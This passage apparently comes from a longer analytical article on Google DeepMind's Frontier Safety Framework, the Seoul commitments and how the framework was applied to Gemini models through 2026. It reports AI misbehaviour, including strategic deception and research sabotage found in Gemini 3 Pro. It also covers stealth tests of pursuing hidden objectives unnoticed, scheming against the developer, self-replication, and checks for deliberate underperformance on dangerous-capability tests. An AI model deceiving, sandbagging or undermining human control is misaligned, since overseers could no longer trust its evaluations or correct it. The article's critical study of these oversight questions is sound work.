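Stein-Perlman also asked whether "deployment" included use inside Google. He worried that a laboratory could use its own models to develop AI, which could be dangerous even if the public never had access to them. Shah answered that the word meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, though deployment level 2 included some internal safeguards and the machine learning research levels would require more thought about internal use. Stein-Perlman replied that those safeguards seemed to be aimed at employees misusing a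 model, while he was more concerned about a model scheming against the company. Shah agreed that the framework did not yet cover this. Under his definition, Google could start internal use of a model that had reached a critical capability level once it had secured the weights, without first meeting the conditions for release.

Both critics found the thresholds high. Stein-Perlman thought six of the seven would be a very big deal in ordinary terms, and about four would matter for the survival of humanity. But he said nobody could call them too high without knowing what protections would apply below them. Mowshowitz called a model that could pay for its own copies a "five alarm fire" and equated the second machine learning research level with the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond human control or understanding. Google put self-replication at level 1, while OpenAI put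 a similar capability at "critical", the highest of its four risk levels.

The early warning evaluations partly address this objection, because they should prompt action well before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic had published a comparable early trigger in its policy, which was success on half of a set of tasks related to self-replication. Google DeepMind had not said what result would trigger its early warning.

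Mowshowitz's other main objection was that the framework had no threshold for persuasion, which he expected the company to add. One of his readers defended the omission, arguing that AI research, autonomy and hacking were much more likely to lead to extreme harm in the next few years. That is a fair reason to give persuasion lower priority. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3 of the framework.

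Mowshowitz still thought that an incomplete and unambitious framework was far better than none, because outsiders could now see the plan and criticize it. He also welcomed that it applied to all of Google, whereas OpenAI's framework did not bind Microsoft, with which OpenAI shared its models.

Google DeepMind said it was "exploring internal policies around alerting relevant stakeholder bodies" and would look into involving independent third parties. It did not promise to publish test results or to announce when a model had passed an early warning evaluation, so the public might not learn of a warning.

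### The Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind probably timed the framework for the AI Seoul Summit. Stein-Perlman suspected that the company had rushed it out before the summit, and had heard that the company's safety team had better and more detailed plans. Lue (2024) presented the framework in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* as a contribution to international discussions about managing risk.

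On 21 May, four days after publishing the framework, Google joined 15 other companies in agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These were voluntary, but they were called commitments, a word Google DeepMind had avoided. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, which Google had technically already done. The UK government's text also listed what the companies should do and explain, and version 1 of Google's framework met only part of it.

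| What the companies agreed to do | What Google DeepMind had in version 1 |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | An aim to test at set intervals |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from trusted parties, including home governments as appropriate | Seven thresholds for "heightened risk", with no mention of government input |
| Explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds | Levels of mitigation, not matched to the thresholds |
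| Not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds | A pause or "additional protocols" |
| Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Nothing specific |
| Be open with the public about how they carry this out | No promise to publish results |
| Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | An intention to explore the question |

The biggest difference, in the fourth row, is that Google agreed in Seoul not to build or release a model in an extreme case, a firmer promise than any in its own framework. It could still set the thresholds itself. It could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It was then supposed to share more detail with trusted parties such as its home government (the US).

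The agreement had no penalties. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it in the UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said regulation would have to accompany it. Stein-Perlman, in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024), thought it was almost the best one could hope for short of companies committing to a specific policy. He regretted that it did not mention scheming or internal deployment, and worried that a company could publish a nearly meaningless framework without anyone noticing, because few people read these documents closely or checked whether companies followed them.

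Google DeepMind published version 2 of the framework on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported. By December 2025, 20 companies had agreed to the Seoul commitments and 12 had published safety policies, according to METR's updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

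## How the framework was applied to later Gemini models, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind revised the framework three times in two years and tested its leading Gemini models against the version in force at the time. The table lists the models that came closest to a critical capability level. An alert means a model crossed the alert threshold, the point at which Google thinks the model may reach the level before the next round of tests.

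| Model | Version | Result | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 2 | Cyber alert | More frequent tests, faster mitigations |
| 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 2 | Cyber and CBRN alerts; CBRN level not ruled out at first | Further analysis, which placed the model below the level |
| 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3 | Cyber alert | Harder tests, continued mitigations |
| 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3 | Cyber alert | Extra cyber tests, continued mitigations |
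| 4 Argon (October 2026) | 3.1 | Biological and cyber levels not ruled out | Release on the strength of safety cases |

### Version 2 and Gemini 2.0

In version 2, Google DeepMind tied the framework's capability levels to particular protections, which it had not done in version 1. It recommended a security level on RAND's scale for each misuse risk: level 2 for CBRN and cyber, level 3 for a model that speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that automates it. It also required a safety case before making generally available any model that had reached a critical capability level. A new, provisional section covered models that deliberately undermine human control, which version 1 had left for later.

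Version 1 of the framework stated testing intervals, but in version 2 Google said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Outsiders could therefore no longer judge whether an alert threshold left a large enough safety buffer.

Google had aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025 and roughly met that target. Version 2 named three internal councils that could approve a response plan, and Google applied that version to Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. But Google DeepMind still called the framework exploratory and wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

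Gemini 2.0, which Google was using by December 2024, fell between the two versions. Google later said its first cyber alert came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and its first CBRN alert from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so Gemini 2.0 either stayed below both thresholds or was never tested. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, Google released 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model and last updated the cards for the two smaller 2.0 models in April 2025, after 2.5 Pro was out.

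### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical capability level, but it reached the alert threshold for "cyber uplift level 1". Version 2 of the framework defined that level as help with high-impact attacks that cuts their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. The main test was a set of 50 hacking challenges, 12 of them hard, that Google had developed with an outside group. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the hard ones.

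That was a long way from a tenfold saving. Google's method, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later explained, was to study more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Experts estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. If phase i costs cᵢ and AI automates a share aᵢ of it, the attack becomes cheaper by the fraction

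Σ aᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ

ignoring the cost of running the AI. Automating half of a phase that makes up a fifth of the cost saves only 10%. A tenfold reduction means saving 90%, so a single phase that AI cannot help with will prevent it if that phase makes up more than a tenth of the cost.

Google released 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the model still had no model card, and that critics considered this a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google then published a six-page card. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its safety information "meager", Fortune later reported. British lawmakers also complained. Google said it was "inaccurate" to claim that it had broken its commitments, and that a fuller technical report would follow when it made the final version of the 2.5 Pro family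 fully available.

Google was relying on a distinction between an early release and a finished product. Version 2 of the framework made a similar distinction by requiring a safety case only before "general availability", meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions. The distinction is a weak defense if the public can already use the model, because people who want to misuse it can too. Google had not broken its own rules, since the framework set no deadline for publishing test results, but it had agreed in Seoul to be open with the public about how it carried out its commitments.

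Google has since improved on both points. In version 3 of the framework, Google DeepMind required a review of the safety case before any external deployment of a model that had reached a misuse level. It also published a separate framework report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month as the model card.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini that spends more computation on reasoning before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card is dated 1 August 2025, reached the alert thresholds for both cyber and CBRN. At first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN level itself, which in version 2 of the framework meant significantly helping an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google said its later analysis confirmed that it had not.

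Version 2 had no explicit rule for this situation, since it required a safety case only for levels that a model "has reached". By November, Google DeepMind was using a separate category for cases where it "cannot rule out" a model "being at the CCL", and said it would mitigate the risk accordingly. This is a sensible addition because tests for dangerous capabilities are imprecise, and a company that waited for proof would often act too late.

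### Version 3 and Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind published version 3 on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the date on Deep Think's card. Its new definitions of the CBRN and cyber levels mattered most for the results. Both required that a model's help lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the aim was to single out the threats that needed the strictest governance. The new cyber definition no longer mentioned a tenfold saving.

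Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it crossed the cyber alert threshold by solving 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for its models and had commissioned 13 harder ones from the same outside group. The older challenges each test one difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The new ones simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to scout a network, break in, map what is inside and break in again. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model was below the critical level.

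A score of 0 out of 13 is good evidence, though its strength depends on how often the model tried. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution. If a model fails n independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 1.5% for 200 attempts but 26% for 10. The score also leaves out partial progress, which could show how soon a model might complete a full attack.

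Google had responded to a warning by improving the test, which version 1 of the framework allowed. But the new challenges are more realistic than the old ones, an outside group helped build them, and Google kept its cyber mitigations in place regardless of the results.

The other three areas were further from their limits, according to Google:

- For manipulation, which version 3 had added, Google recruited 610 people online. Some discussed an issue with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them, and others read flashcards with arguments on the same issue. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behavior more than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than 2.5 Pro. It did use manipulative techniques more often than 2.5 Pro.
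- For AI research, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of engineering problems that take a person several hours each. The model scored well below the alert threshold.
- For misalignment, the model solved 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth, in which it had to pursue a hidden objective without raising suspicion.

Outside testers were more concerned about misalignment. They found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and that it was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though not consistently. Google's experts accepted that the deception could affect users in rare cases, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. That argument will weaken as models improve, unless the tendency to deceive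 also declines.

### Why the CBRN alert disappeared

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the CBRN alert in August. Gemini 3 Pro did not set it off in November, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning experiments and about as well on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories.

Google attributed the result to the new definition, which it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Suppose a model doubles an amateur's chance of carrying out an attack that would kill 10,000 people, from one in a million to two in a million. That might count as a "substantial increase" in ability under version 2, but expected deaths per attempt would rise by only 0.01. Whether that amounts to severe expected harm depends on how many people would try, which was not part of the test in version 2.

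Google also had new evidence from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work related to a biological threat, some with language models (including Gemini 2.5 Pro) and others with only the internet. Google counted the preliminary results among the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give enough help to cause severe harm. The trial bears directly on whether a model that can answer questions also helps people do the work, but it involved an older model and only novices. Google's outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time for people with technical training and was of little use, or even a hindrance, to people with less, so a trial of novices would miss most of the benefit.

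Google moved the threshold after a model had crossed it, and the timing looks suspicious. The new definition also leaves more to the company's judgment, because it relies on estimates of harm that Google itself calls "highly uncertain" for lack of historical data. Google could easily have allayed the suspicion by reporting Gemini 3 Pro's result under both the old and new thresholds.

The cyber alert continued under the new definitions, and Google kept its CBRN mitigations even though it no longer had a CBRN alert. This suggests that Google did not redefine the levels just to end an alert. Google had also already decided that Deep Think was below the critical level as version 2 defined it. The revision therefore changed a warning but probably had little effect on how Google protected Gemini 3 Pro. It matters more for later models, because an alert triggers a response plan.

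### Gemini 3.1 Pro and version 3.1

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, again exceeded the alert threshold only for cyber, but Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports progress in other areas. Google had described the previous model's CBRN information as "occasionally actionable", and it described the new model's as "highly accurate and actionable" but still not novel or complete enough at the critical stages. Gemini 3.1 Pro also succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently.

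It also scored 1.27 on RE-Bench, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where 1 is the score of a human-written solution. On one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google's alert threshold for AI research is therefore well above the human reference score. Setting it that high is defensible because RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of a researcher's job, but Google did not publish the threshold.

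Google also wrote in the card that it tested its models "at a fixed cadence" and after any significant jump in capability, but it did not give the interval. Version 3 had tied further assessments to new capabilities and better performance, not to a schedule.

On 17 April, Google DeepMind published version 3.1, which added tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe, including one for CBRN attacks. The CBRN level partly makes up for the narrower definition in version 3, because a model can now need a risk assessment and mitigations before it poses a threat of severe harm.

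The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness. It applies to a model capable enough that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards, which is almost word for word the definition of an earlier critical level for misalignment. Google moved this ability from its critical category to one for less extreme harm, but the rules for it became stricter. The old level was only illustrative, and Google had no set conditions for accepting the risk. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches the tracked level must undergo periodic risk assessments that include high-risk uses inside Google, and the company must add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

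### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

In October 2026, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the biological and cyber levels. It released the model based on safety cases, so the decision depended on safeguards and no longer on the model's lack of capability.

Version 3.1 lists factors that such a case may take into account, including how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected, Google may count its own release as adding little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

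Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first model card on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers how well the safeguards hold up against jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology, and whether Argon recognized the CBRN tests and deliberately did badly on them. A low score supports the claim that a model is below a threshold only if the model didn't underperform on purpose.

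Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* on 30 September that Google had given the model to defenders first. A staggered release makes sense for a model that may be good at hacking, because defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Version 3.1 of the framework lets Google release a model to a small group of trusted testers without the full assessment if its internal reviewers accept the risk. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October.

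Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although it was automating some components of the work with people still involved. This finding depends on the baseline used. Version 2 of the framework gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of what would count. Versions 3 and 3.1 refer only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number or a fixed period. The baseline could therefore rise as AI speeds up research, and a gradual acceleration might never seem substantial.

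Google announced Carbon two weeks later, on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, described it as the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Google DeepMind's list of model cards had no entry for Carbon in early November, although it had one dated 5 November for a different model. Under version 3.1, Carbon would need a full assessment before general release if it came from a new training run. If it was a later version of Argon, it would need one only if its gains could undermine Google's reasons for accepting Argon's risks. Better hacking ability could do so, because Google had been unable to rule out the cyber level for Argon.

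### How outsiders assessed the framework

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewed Google's stealth and situational awareness tests in July 2025. It credited the tests with a high level of detail and noted that Google had made them public, but cautioned that they measured whether a model could deceive people, not whether it tended to. Google has since partly addressed this through the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro and an assessment of cheating and overreach in the Argon report.

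Outsiders have had less success finding out who tests the models. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog objected that Google had not named the groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro. Named testers could at least confirm the basic facts and say whether they had serious concerns, even if their full reports took longer.

The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the April 2026 version an improvement, chiefly for its tracked levels and stronger security standard, but found the new section on governance thin and saw little external accountability. The framework's text supports both criticisms. Version 2 named the three councils that might approve a response plan, whereas version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so it does not identify who has to accept a safety case like Argon's. It also does not require anyone outside Google to review one.
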